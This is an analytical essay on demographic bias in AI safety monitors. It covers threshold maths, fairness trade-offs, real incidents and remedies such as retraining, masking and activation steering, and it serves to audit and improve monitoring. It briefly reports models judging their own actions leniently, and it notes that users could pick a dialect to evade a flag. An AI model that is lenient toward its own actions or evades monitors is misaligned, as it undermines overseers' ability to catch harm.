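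Labels can reach a monitor without anyone deciding to include them. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a system in which components pass along the names of the models that produced their outputs. A user's name can also reach a monitor. Claude Code's classifier receives the agent's commands, which often contain file paths with the user's name in them. A path beginning "/home/mohammed" is a demographic cue, though it gives no information about whether a command is safe.

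### The missing experiment

A direct test would show a monitor the same logs of agent actions, some harmless and some harmful, and change only the agent's label. Existing benchmarks could supply the logs. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) contains benign cases and misbehavior, and reports misses and false alarms separately. *HINTBench* (2026) has complete agent logs marked safe or unsafe, from tasks in which the user's instructions were harmless and nobody was attacking the agent.

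Each log would need several versions:

- no label
- a meaningless code, such as "Agent 7"
- first names that suggest different genders and ethnic groups
- the names of different AI companies
- different permissions

The meaningless code would show whether the monitor reacts to any label at all. The test would need several names per group, because Bob and Charlie got different results in Mini-Mafia. The monitor should judge each version in a fresh conversation and, if it can, return a score as well as a verdict.

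Many of the harmless logs should look suspicious. *Parallax* (2026) reports that one guardrail blocked none of 50 ordinary, legitimate actions at its default setting and 18 of 50 at its strictest. At the default setting, a label that made the guardrail slightly stricter might not change any of these verdicts.

The table gives invented results for difficult logs, with a different effect for each label.

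| Label | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 | Baseline |
| First name X | 85% | 26% | 1.68 | −0.20 | Monitor flags more readily |
| First name Y | 74% | 26% | 1.29 | 0.00 | Monitor discriminates less well |
| "Your own" | 74% | 15% | 1.68 | 0.20 | Monitor flags less readily |

Names X and Y cause the same number of false alarms, but only name X matches the main result of the shooting experiments.

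The experiment wouldn't have to be large. Suppose name X changes the monitor's verdict from pass to flag on 8% of harmless logs and from flag to pass on 2%. A paired test on about 215 harmless logs would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With separate logs for each label, the auditor would need about 770 per label. Comparing d′ and c would also require a few hundred harmful logs, and testing many names would require more logs of both kinds.

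A monitor should show no difference in c or d′ between first names. For makers and permissions, the auditor would also need to know how often each kind of agent does something dangerous. Without those rates, the auditor couldn't tell whether a lower criterion for one company's agents was a prejudice or a sensible adjustment. Even a monitor with accurate rates might adjust too far, as most of the assistant models in Laubrock's study did when the prompt gave them a base rate.

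## Where should the threshold sit when errors have unequal costs?

A monitor's best threshold depends on how common threats are, how much harm each kind of error does, and how well the monitor distinguishes threats from harmless cases. When threats are very rare, most alarms are false even at the best threshold. If real threats are more common in one group, minimizing total harm means flagging people in that group on less evidence, and people disagree about whether this is fair.

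### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a monitor gives a message a score of x. Flagging the message does harm if it is harmless, and passing it does harm if it is a threat. The monitor should therefore flag it when

P(threat given x) × cost of a miss > P(harmless given x) × cost of a false alarm

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the message is a threat are the odds before anyone reads it, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times as likely a threat is to get the score x as a harmless message is. Rearranging the inequality, the monitor should flag when the likelihood ratio exceeds

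β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If the scores of threats and harmless messages are equally spread out, with averages of d′/2 and −d′/2, the likelihood ratio at x is e^(d′x). It equals β when x is ln β / d′, so the best criterion is

c = ln β / d′

In the earlier example, the monitor had a d′ of 2.93 for groups A and B. If one message in 10,000 is a real threat and a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, β is 9,999/1,000, or about 10, and the best c at that sensitivity is 0.79. The monitor then catches 75% of the threats and wrongly flags 1.2% of the harmless messages. The table compares this threshold with three alternatives for a million messages, counting each false alarm as one unit of harm.

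| Policy | Threats missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 100 | 0 | 100,000 |
| c = 0.79 | 25 | 12,200 | 37,000 |
| c = 0.18 (group A's criterion) | 10 | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| Flag everything | 0 | 999,900 | 999,900 |

At the best threshold, only about 0.6% of the flags are correct. Raising the threshold to improve that figure would do more harm than good under these assumptions.

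The rule gives an odd result for the video game that Correll and colleagues used in 2002. Half of the men in the game were armed. A wrong choice cost a player 50 points compared with a right one if the man was armed, and 25 points if he wasn't, so β was 0.5. For students with a d′ of about 2.48, the best criterion was −0.28. Their actual criterion was −0.24 for Black targets and 0.03 for White ones. Judged by the points alone, they were nearly right about Black men and too reluctant to shoot White men. This was still a bias, because race carried no information about who was armed, but a gap between two groups doesn't show which group's threshold is wrong. (The researchers chose the points, which are no guide to the costs of a real shooting.)

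### What happens if one group's base rate doubles

Now suppose two in 10,000 messages from a second group are threats, and nothing else changes. β halves to about 5, and the best c falls to 0.55. The monitor catches 82% of the second group's threats but wrongly flags 2.2% of the harmless messages. A harmless member of this group is nearly twice as likely to face a false alarm as a harmless member of the first group, although their messages are no more threatening.

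With these costs, the monitor should flag any message that has more than a 1 in 1,001 chance of being a threat. That probability corresponds to a threshold score of 0.79 in the first group and 0.55 in the second. "The same threshold for everyone" can therefore mean requiring the same probability of a threat or the same amount of evidence in the message, and this monitor can't do both.

If errors cost the same in both groups, we can also calculate the difference in base rates that would justify a given gap in c. The students in the 2002 study shot as if the odds of being armed were about twice as high for Black men. NSFW-T, the image-prompt filter with a lower criterion for African American English, behaved as if the odds of harm were about 2.5 times as high in that dialect as in standard English. The true base rates were equal by design in both experiments, so neither gap was justified there.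 The filter experiment didn't measure how often real users' prompts in each dialect are harmful.

### The case for letting base rates count

Most of the debate about base rates concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely the police are to arrest them again. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica called COMPAS biased, based on its ratings of defendants in a Florida county. Among those who had no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of White defendants.

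In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) weighed the benefit of detaining defendants before trial, which arises when a defendant would otherwise have committed a violent crime, against the cost, which is always present. They proved that a court gets the best balance by detaining everyone above a single probability of violent crime, whatever their race. To equalize false alarm rates, the court would need separate thresholds, perhaps detaining White defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6. They see a single threshold as a form of equality because it holds everyone to the same standard, but they acknowledge that it can produce stark racial disparities. Their calculation also leaves out the long-term effects of detention.

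In *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), the philosopher Robert Long goes further and argues that unequal false alarm rates aren't unfair in themselves. In his example, the organizers of a caving trip must exclude anyone over six feet tall, but know only each person's stride length. A given stride means the same chance of being too tall for a man as for a woman. Men are taller on average, so more of them exceed the cut-off. Without considering anyone's sex, the organizers wrongly exclude 40 of the 80 men who would have fit (50%) and 20 of the 100 women who would have fit (20%). To equalize these rates, they would have to exclude some women while accepting men who were just as likely to be too tall.

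*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that at a fixed threshold the false alarm rate rises with the base rate, so it is hard for auditors to tell whether a gap in error rates comes from discrimination or from a real difference in risk.

The caving example is easier to accept than a monitor with a different threshold for each group. The organizers consider each person's stride and ignore sex, but the monitor can give two messages the same score of 0.65 and flag only the one from the second group. So Long's argument better defends a rule that ignores group but has unequal results than one that takes group into account. It also can't justify a gap between minimal pairs. Someone defending that gap would have to show that the demographic cue itself is evidence of danger.

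### Records that don't match reality

The base rate in the formula is the true share of threats, but a developer has only records. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) warns that COMPAS data record new arrests, not new crimes. She cites FBI figures showing that American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, the data will exaggerate that group's base rate.

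Suppose both groups send one threat per 10,000 messages, but the records wrongly show two for the second group. Lowering that group's criterion to 0.55 would catch seven more threats per million messages but cause about 9,800 more false alarms. At the assumed costs, this is a net loss, and it falls on harmless members of the second group.

A developer could check the records by having people read randomly chosen messages, but telling a rate of one in 10,000 from two in 10,000 would take about 235,000 messages per group, by the sample-size formula used earlier for false alarms. Reading that many private messages would itself be a serious intrusion.

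Biased records can also get worse over time. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police officer who visits one of two areas each day. The more crimes the records show for an area, the more likely the officer is to go there, and any crime the officer discovers is added to the records. If visits uncover crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second area. If the two rates are equal, the visits can still settle into an unequal split, which depends partly on the initial records.

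Crimes that residents report reduce this effect because they don't depend on where the officer goes. If reported crimes get a tenth of the weight and crimes discovered by officers get the rest, Ensign and colleagues' formula sends 38% of patrols to the safer area, which has 48% of the crime. With equal weights, it sends 46%, which is close to correct.

A chat monitor probably has few independent reports to correct it, since hardly anyone else sees a private conversation. Unlike the officer, it can check every message, but its flags still determine which conversations staff read and which confirmed cases enter the records. *When Security AI Isn't Neutral*, an article in the trade publication SecurityInfoWatch, describes a more direct loop in video surveillance. If a company retrains its system on unconfirmed alerts, the system becomes more sensitive to the harmless behavior that triggered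 false ones.

Ignoring base rates may also raise the total cost of errors less than the formula suggests. Suppose the second group's threat rate really is double the first's, but the monitor keeps a criterion of 0.79 for everyone. In a million of the second group's messages, it would miss 14 more threats than at that group's best threshold, but raise about 9,800 fewer false alarms. The total cost would be only about 7% above the minimum, because it changes slowly near the best threshold. This holds only for modest differences in base rates. If the second group's rate were ten times the first's, keeping the same criterion would put the total cost over 80% above the minimum.

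### The claim to be judged on one's own conduct

Another objection would apply even if the records were perfect. Corbett-Davies and colleagues quote Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, who criticized risk tools by arguing that "equal justice can only mean individualized justice". On this view, a harmless person shouldn't face more suspicion because of what others in their group have done.

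Every prediction a monitor makes relies on data from other people. A monitor treats "how do I build a bomb" as evidence of a threat because of what other people who wrote such things went on to do, or because of how annotators labeled similar messages. If using such data were always unfair, every monitor would be unfair.

But conduct differs from group membership as evidence because people can usually choose whether to write a threatening sentence. They can't choose their ethnicity, and few can easily change the dialect they grew up with. A rule based on conduct therefore gives a harmless person some way to avoid suspicion, while a rule based on group membership gives them none and can burden the same person again and again. I think this is the strongest objection to group thresholds, although it doesn't establish how many additional missed threats would be acceptable to avoid using them.

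### What the impossibility results rule out

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that three reasonable demands usually conflict. Applied to a monitor that gives each person a probability of being a threat, the demands are:

- Calibration: in each group, 20% of the people who get a score of 20% are real threats, and likewise for every other score.
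- Harmless people get the same average score in both groups.
- Real threats get the same average score in both groups.

A monitor can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates.

The proof starts with calibration, which means that the scores in a group add up to the number of threats in it. If a group has base rate p, and its harmless people have an average score of x and its threats an average score of y, then (1 − p)x + py = p. This equation gives a straight line in x and y for each group. The second and third demands require x and y to be the same for both groups, so the point (x, y) must lie on both lines. If the base rates differ, the lines cross only where x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction.

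Chouldechova proved a similar result for yes-or-no verdicts, using the equation

FA = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × H

where PPV is the share of flags that are correct. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and the same hit rate, their false alarm rates must differ. For example, if the monitor above used a criterion of 0.79 for both groups, its error rates would be equal, but 0.6% of its flags would be correct in the first group and 1.2% in the second. The cost-based rule equalizes neither measure. It gives false alarm rates of 1.2% and 2.2%, and PPVs of 0.61% and 0.74%.

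These theorems leave developers several options. A developer can equalize a monitor's hit rates and false alarm rates across groups by accepting unequal PPVs. Chouldechova thinks this may sometimes be the best choice, and notes that using a separate cut-off for each group is one way to do it. A developer could instead equalize PPVs and false alarm rates and accept unequal miss rates, but for COMPAS this would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who were later arrested again, up from 28%.

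The conflict also shrinks if the monitor gets better at telling harmful cases from harmless ones. If its d′ rose from 2.93 to 4, the best false alarm rates for the two groups would fall from 1.2% and 2.2% to 0.5% and 0.8%.

The theorems do not account for every gap between groups, because a monitor's error rates can differ far more than the groups' base rates require. In an audit with minimal pairs, the base rates are equal by construction, so neither theorem makes a gap unavoidable.

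### A miss: Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a Canadian town. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that the company's automated monitor detected the account and that human reviewers then banned it (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required before it would contact the police. The miss therefore came from the threshold for referring an account to the police, not the threshold for flagging one.

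OpenAI had loosened that rule by the time of the letter. Reviewers no longer require that a user has discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if the company found it today. After the attacker's name became public, the company also discovered that the attacker had used a second account. In April 2026, OpenAI said it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

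One terrible miss doesn't prove that the old threshold was wrong, since even the best threshold in the worked example misses a quarter of the threats. To judge the old threshold, we would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI had reviewed and how many of their owners were harmless. But the case shows how much harm a miss can do. *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the province sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to notify the authorities.

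In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Michael Geist argued against lowering the standard for reporting users to the police. He warned that users could face police investigations over private writing, and that the duty to report might extend to email and stored documents. He wanted companies to publish their standards and the number of reports they make.

OpenAI has since released one such number. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't state how many referrals led to arrests or charges. We can't calculate a false alarm rate from this. OpenAI did point to a news report about one person it had referred, a Brazilian farmer whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies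 that he is guilty and objects that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027.

### A false alarm: the Kenwood High School case

On October 20, 2025, a 16-year-old put an empty bag of Doritos in his pocket outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert, an AI system that looks for guns in the school district's camera footage, raised an alarm. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported that police officers soon arrived, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him.

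The district's safety staff had already caught the mistake. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m. and the reviewers canceled it by 7:06. But the principal, who had also received the alert and hadn't noticed the cancellation, reported it to the school's police officer at 7:17, and the first patrol officers arrived at 7:23. Schools in Charles County, also in Maryland, use the same system, but only their security team receives the alerts.

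According to The Banner, a state inspector general later found that Omnilert had sent thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% had required a call to the police. The inspector general also concluded that the student's hand movement had set off the alert, whereas the company had blamed the lighting and the look of the bag.

The student is Black, and his grandfather believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software considers moving objects and not race. That reasoning is weak because a system can make more errors for one group without ever receiving a person's race. But a single false alarm can't show bias either. Testing for it would require matched footage of people of different races holding the same objects. Such systems do misidentify harmless objects. SecurityInfoWatch reports that a Florida middle school went into lockdown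 in December 2025 after one mistook a clarinet for a gun.

### Refusals, bans and police visits

One threshold can't suit refusals, bans and police visits, because mistakes in each do different amounts of harm. A wrong refusal usually wastes a few minutes of a user's time. A wrongly banned user can lose their saved work and access to a tool they need, although they can appeal. A wrong police visit can lead to handcuffs or worse, and no appeal can undo it; the Kenwood student is now in therapy.

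The table applies the rule to each action, with the same d′ of 2.93 and one threat in 10,000 messages. The cost ratios are invented.

| Action | Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Act if the probability exceeds | Hit rate | False alarms per million messages | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1,000 | 0.1% | 75% | 12,200 | 0.6% |
| Ban | 100 | 1% | 46% | 1,200 | 4% |
| Police visit | 10 | 9% | 19% | 66 | 22% |

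With these ratios, a monitor's flag alone would be a poor reason to call the police. Most visits would go to harmless people, and the police would still hear about fewer than one in five real threats. This is a good reason for companies to have people investigate first, since reading the surrounding conversation can help them catch more real threats while applying a higher threshold.

The harm from a miss also depends on the action, because it includes only the harm that the action would have prevented. Refusing to explain something available in any library prevents very little. Banning an account prevents less if its owner can open another, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did. A police visit might prevent a massacre. If a police visit increases the harm prevented by the same factor as the harm of a false alarm, the ratio stays at 1,000 and there is no longer a case for a stricter police threshold.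 Much of the disagreement between British Columbia and Geist is over this ratio, and nobody has good data on it.

False alarms may also harm some groups more than others. Corbett-Davies and colleagues assume that detention costs the same for everyone, but note that relaxing this assumption wouldn't significantly change their formal results. Even Cesario accepts that police uses of force other than shootings show racial bias. If a wrongful police visit is more dangerous for members of one group, the cost-based rule requires more evidence before sending the police to them. In the worked example, if a false alarm did twice as much harm to members of the group with the doubled base rate, β would be nearly identical for both groups, and so would the best threshold.

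## What reduces cue-driven errors?

Retraining a monitor on examples from the affected group looks like the most promising remedy, although the evidence comes from one small classifier. Telling a model to ignore demographics has mostly failed. Hiding the demographic cue can help if it is unrelated to the threat, but not if the threat is against a demographic group.

The remedy depends on the fault. If a cue shifts the criterion, a developer can try to move it back with instructions or a separate threshold. If the monitor is worse at telling one group's threats from its harmless messages, no threshold will fix that, and the monitor needs better training. If the cue is irrelevant, the developer can try to keep it from influencing the monitor at all.

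### Instructions and definitions

Instructions are the easiest remedy to try. In the dispatch audit, Guey and colleagues told the models to classify each call "based solely on the nature and circumstances of the incident described". Demographic cues still shifted the models' classifications of the ambiguous calls by an average of 0.207 levels. Guey and colleagues did not test the models without the instruction, so it may still have reduced the bias.

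Wang and Song ran their hate speech test with and without HateCheck's definition of hate speech. Adding the definition lowered Hy4's excess misses for women from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6. Neither change was significant, but the intervals include useful improvements of up to 3.7 points for Hy4 and 4.1 for DeepSeek. The definition clearly made detection worse for immigrants, with Hy4's excess misses rising from 2.9 to 6.7 points. It mentions national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and in 13 cases that Hy4 had caught without the definition, its stated reason for the miss was that immigrants weren't on the list.

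Instructions have also failed in decisions about applicants. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) asked two small models to admit or reject university applicants whose names suggested their race. Their bias score is 0 if applicants with the same qualifications always get the same decision, and 50 if the model always accepts applicants of two races and rejects those of the other two.

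| Instruction added | Gemma: bias score | Gemma: change in admissions | Llama: bias score | Llama: change in admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | – | 14.2 | – |
| Do not discriminate | 19.6 | −25 points | 0.9 | +47 points |
| Do not discriminate; it is illegal and unethical | 23.1 | −13 points | 0.1 | +48 points |
| It is very important that demographics not matter | 5.5 | −52 points | 0.0 | +48 points |
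| We do not support affirmative action | 0.0 | −55 points | 16.5 | +28 points |

Gemma's perfect score in the last row came from rejecting everyone, and Llama's low scores came from accepting nearly everyone. A monitor that flagged every message would also have no gap between groups.

Larger models have done better, but only in simple tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave résumés and a warning against bias to models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. The models showed little bias until the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a rule to interview only the top 10%. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favor of Black and female candidates. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a statement supporting diversity and a request for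 the model's reasoning. Neither consistently reduced gender bias, though the request for reasoning made models up to 40% less likely to hire a candidate.

An instruction such as "be careful" mostly shifts the monitor's criterion for flagging messages from every group, because it contains no information about which messages are dangerous or which group the monitor misjudges. In the earlier example, groups A and B had false alarm rates of 5% and 10% at the same sensitivity. If an instruction to be careful lowers the cut-off by 0.3 for both groups, the rates rise to 8.9% and 16.3%. An instruction to flag only clear threats might instead raise the cut-off by 0.3, and the rates would fall to 2.6% and 5.7%. The gap would shrink in percentage points, but harmless members of group B would still face more than twice as many false alarms, and the difference in c would still be 0.36.

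More specific instructions could work better, but models don't always follow them. The prompt in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) defined brief, mild or incidental uses of sensitive expressions as safe, but some models still flagged inoffensive, positively worded content.

### A separate threshold for each group

A developer can correct a shifted criterion by using a different cut-off for each group. This requires a monitor that returns a score, such as *FlexGuard* (2026), a guard model designed to work at several levels of strictness.

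The results for the image-prompt filter NSFW-T show how well this could work. In the table, each dialect's cut-off is moved until its false alarm rate matches the 15.6% for standard English. This calculation assumes equal spreads, as did the earlier ones from this filter's published rates.

| Dialect | Old false alarm rate | Change in cut-off | Old hit rate | New hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.6% | None | 72% | 72% |
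| African American | 32.4% | +0.55 | 88% | 73% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | +0.85 | 76% | 44% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | +0.22 | 74% | 67% |
| Indian | 15.7% | +0.01 | 69% | 69% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | −0.39 | 73% | 84% |

The new cut-off works well for African American English but badly for Chicano English, where the filter had also lost sensitivity. If the cut-off were instead set to match the hit rate for standard English, the false alarm rate for Chicano English would still be about 38%.

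The monitor would also have to identify the dialect before choosing a cut-off, and it would sometimes misidentify it. People who wanted to avoid a flag could write in whichever dialect had the highest cut-off.

The legal objection to group-specific thresholds is that two people could send equally suspicious messages and be treated differently because of their race or religion. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 doesn't cover chat monitors, but it prohibits employers from using different cut-off scores by race, religion or sex in employment tests. A police department or public school that set thresholds by race would face strict scrutiny under the Constitution, which requires a compelling purpose and a narrowly tailored rule. Private companies may face fewer restrictions, although the Civil Rights Act of 1866 prohibits racial discrimination in contracts, which could include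 a user's agreement with a chatbot company.

In the European Union, the Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits treating people less favorably because of their racial or ethnic origin when they seek goods or services, and it applies to private companies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of data that reveal someone's ethnicity or religion, which a monitor would need to apply a different threshold to each group. The AI Act lets some developers use such data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. This exception helps with audits, but it doesn't clearly permit a monitor to look up a user's ethnicity before every verdict.

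Keeping a single threshold isn't necessarily legally safe either. The Race Equality Directive prohibits neutral rules that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without a good justification, and a single threshold that doubles false alarms for one dialect might be such a rule. It is uncertain how courts would apply any of these laws to a chat monitor.

### Retraining

Retraining avoids much of the legal objection because the developer needs group labels only during training, and the same model and threshold then apply to everyone. It can also restore lost sensitivity.

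After their dialect audit, Kim and colleagues tested retraining by training DistilBERT, the small language model on which NSFW-T is built, to tell their harmful prompts from their harmless ones. They varied the share of training prompts in standard English but kept the total number constant. They kept each prompt and its five dialect versions together in either the training set or the test set, so the classifier couldn't do well by memorizing the same prompt in another dialect.

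They also tried two techniques for training sets with very little dialect. The first, group-balanced batches, trains the model on small batches that contain, on average, equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts from each dialect. The second, a worst-group loss, trains the model to reduce errors in the group with the most errors instead of the average error.

The next table shows the average gap in false alarm rate between the dialects and standard English, with the standard deviation across ten runs that differed only in their random seed.

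| Share of standard English | Method | False alarm gap (points) | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Ordinary training | 11.47 ± 7.35 | 68.2% |
| 99.5% | Ordinary training | 5.24 ± 6.80 | 84.6% |
| 99.5% | Group-balanced batches | 3.00 ± 5.56 | 90.8% |
| 99.5% | Balanced batches and worst-group loss | 2.93 ± 5.92 | 91.5% |
| 99% | Ordinary training | 0.12 ± 0.25 | 99.5% |
| One-sixth | Ordinary training | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 99.95% |

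Training on standard English alone produced a large gap, and balanced data removed it. The evidence for the two techniques is much weaker. At 99.5% standard English, the standard deviations are larger than the gaps, and Kim and colleagues note that the problem appeared in only some runs. If the runs are independent, the drop from 5.24 to 3.00 has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so it could easily be chance. The further drop to 2.93 is negligible.

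Adding about 20 dialect prompts to the training set of about 4,150 nearly eliminated the gap, a far larger effect than either technique had. The addition lowered the share of standard English from 99.5% to 99% and brought the total to roughly eight prompts per dialect.

This result may not hold for a real monitor. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so the classifier could have learned to recognize a prompt's source instead of its harm. Its nearly perfect accuracy suggests that the task was easy. It would be harder for a guard to tell a question about fireworks from a question about bombs. The same language model also translated the prompts into dialect for both training and testing, so we don't know whether the fix would work for people who speak these dialects.

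The experiment also can't show whether the retraining fixed a lower criterion or poorer sensitivity. The accuracy figures imply that the classifier caught nearly every harmful prompt in every dialect, even when it had trained only on standard English. The two faults are hard to tell apart when hit rates are this close to 100%.

Dong and colleagues provide better evidence that retraining can improve sensitivity, though they studied decisions about using tools and did not compare groups. Training models on correct answers raised their sensitivity and moved their criterion. The researchers could also move the criterion separately by adding a fixed pattern to a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. On one test, this changed Mistral-Small 24B's criterion from 0.39 to −0.13, which made it much more likely to use a tool and lowered its accuracy by 3.2 points. A developer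 who wants to restore lost sensitivity therefore needs correct labels for the affected group's messages. If annotators wrongly mark a dialect as offensive, as they did in the tweets that Sap and colleagues studied, training on more of those labels could worsen the bias.

### Masking names, dialect and agent labels

Masking replaces a demographic cue with a neutral placeholder before the monitor receives the text. If a developer masks every reference to religion in the fireworks question, it becomes "I'm [X] and my [X] is setting off fireworks for [X]. How far back should the crowd stand?" The masked question still contains all the information needed to judge the danger.

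"Someone should get rid of the Muslims on our street" and "Someone should get rid of the wasps on our street" become identical if the developer masks "Muslims" and "wasps", so the monitor can't tell a threat from a request for pest control. Even when the masked sentence is obviously violent, masking can hide the motive. One of Wang and Song's test sentences threatens to murder "that trans person". With the identity masked, a monitor for violence should still flag the sentence, but a monitor for hate speech lacks the evidence it needs.

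Replacing a group's name with a placeholder such as [RELIGIOUS GROUP] would be a reasonable compromise, because it would hide which group the speaker is attacking but still show that it is a religious one. It wouldn't help with slurs, whose meaning depends on the group and the speaker. Another option is to mask a group's name only when it is incidental. *Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models* trained simple classifiers on models' activations to tell incidental mentions of demographics from ones presented as relevant to a decision. The classifiers reached an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.82 for a method that only counted words. However, language models wrote all 903 prompts, and the study did not test masking.

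Masking also leaves other cues in place. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 language models choose one person from each pair. When choosing someone for something desirable, such as a promotion, the models chose the woman 56.4% of the time. Removing the gender field reduced this only to 54.1%, probably because the names remained. Removing the ethnicity field eliminated a very small ethnic difference, even though the names remained in that case too.

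The unfavorable choices in Rozado's experiment, such as which of two social media posts to flag or which of two suspects to arrest, are closer to threat monitoring. The models showed no significant ethnic differences in these choices. Overall, they picked men slightly but significantly more often than women (51.3% against 48.7%). Assigning blame for relationship conflicts was the only individual scenario with a significant gender difference. There was therefore little bias for masking to remove in the tasks most like a monitor's.

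A résumé can reveal race even without a name. Karvonen and Marks added alumni network memberships to anonymous résumés, from either historically Black colleges (Howard and Morehouse) or mostly White ones (Georgetown and Emory), and found that these could also bias the models. In a chat, dialect can also reveal race. Haq and Saldías found that stated identities and dialect changed a model's responses in different ways, so masking "I'm Black" wouldn't make a message in African American English neutral.

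Developers could rewrite dialect into standard English before a monitor checks it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) objects that translating a user's text erases the dialect instead of fixing the bias against it. This objection is weaker if only the monitor gets the translation and the assistant still answers the original. But the translator can soften a threat, misread slang or refuse to translate. When the researchers used Gemini to translate 17,495 tweets, its safety filter blocked only ten, but this still means that the translator also acts as a monitor and adds its own errors.

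A developer could remove arbitrary labels for AI agents, such as first names, and replace "/home/mohammed" with "/home/user" in file paths. The monitor should still receive the agent's permissions, because they affect how dangerous a command is. I know of no published test of hiding agent labels. Hiding them probably wouldn't fix most of the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found in models judging their own actions, because the label explained little of that effect.

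### Editing the model's activations

If a monitor can infer a person's race from a college or a name, hiding individual words may not be enough. Karvonen and Marks instead edited the model's activations. They averaged the activations separately for prompts about Black people and prompts about White people, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction representing race. For each new résumé, they moved the activations along this direction to the midpoint between the two groups. They did the same for gender.

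This reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5% in every test, and usually below 1%. It also worked when the only cue was a college. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by less than 0.5% for two of the models and by 1% to 3.7% for others.

Nguyen and Tan had less success with a related method. Averaging out the part of the activations that represented race reduced Gemma's bias by 37% to 57%, but the method could fail when they changed the prompt's format or stated the applicant's race explicitly. They used smaller models and located the representation of race differently, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

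Neither study tested a threat monitor. An edited monitor might, like a masked one, fail to recognize that a threat is racist. Developers can use these methods only on models whose activations they can access.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* applied a similar technique, called activation steering, to dialect. Its researchers calculated the average difference between a model's activations for tweets in African American English and for the same tweets in standard English. They then added this difference at four layers of the model to make it treat the dialect as more normal. They tested six open-weight models on two tasks:

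- **Sentiment:** Steering increased how often a model gave both versions of a tweet the same label (positive, neutral or negative). The rate rose from 74% to 86% for Phi-4 and from 51% to 65% for Llama 3.1 70B.
- **Continuing a text:** After a passage in African American English, Phi-4 chose the continuation in the same dialect 58% of the time, up from 39%.

Steering reduced the bias more than prompting or light retraining did, but didn't remove it. The researchers did not test safety flags, and their measure of consistency wouldn't be enough to evaluate a monitor, because a monitor could be consistent by wrongly flagging both versions of a message.

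### Human review and appeal

People can correct a monitor's false alarms if they judge the message for themselves, but there is little direct evidence on how often reviewers of AI flags do this. The best figures on corrected errors come from social media. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers a year of independent appeals under the EU's Digital Services Act. When the centre could examine the content, it overturned 52% of platforms' decisions to remove a post. Among these cases, it overturned 12 of 20 removals for violence and crime and 22 of 36 for dangerous organizations or individuals.

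These figures show that someone who takes a fresh look at a decision often disagrees with it. They don't mean that half of all removals were wrong, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. They also don't show whether a machine or a person made the original mistake, or which groups the users belonged to.

Users with suspended accounts have the hardest time getting that fresh look. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but could review fewer than 150, because platforms usually didn't provide the content. It overturned 35% of those it reviewed. Across all types of dispute, it decided more than 7,000 cases in the user's favor by default. Platforms don't always follow appeals decisions, either. According to DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, another appeals body, User Rights, found the platform's decision unjustified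 in 84.4% of its concluded cases, but by its own overall measure, platforms handled the content as it recommended only 64.9% of the time.

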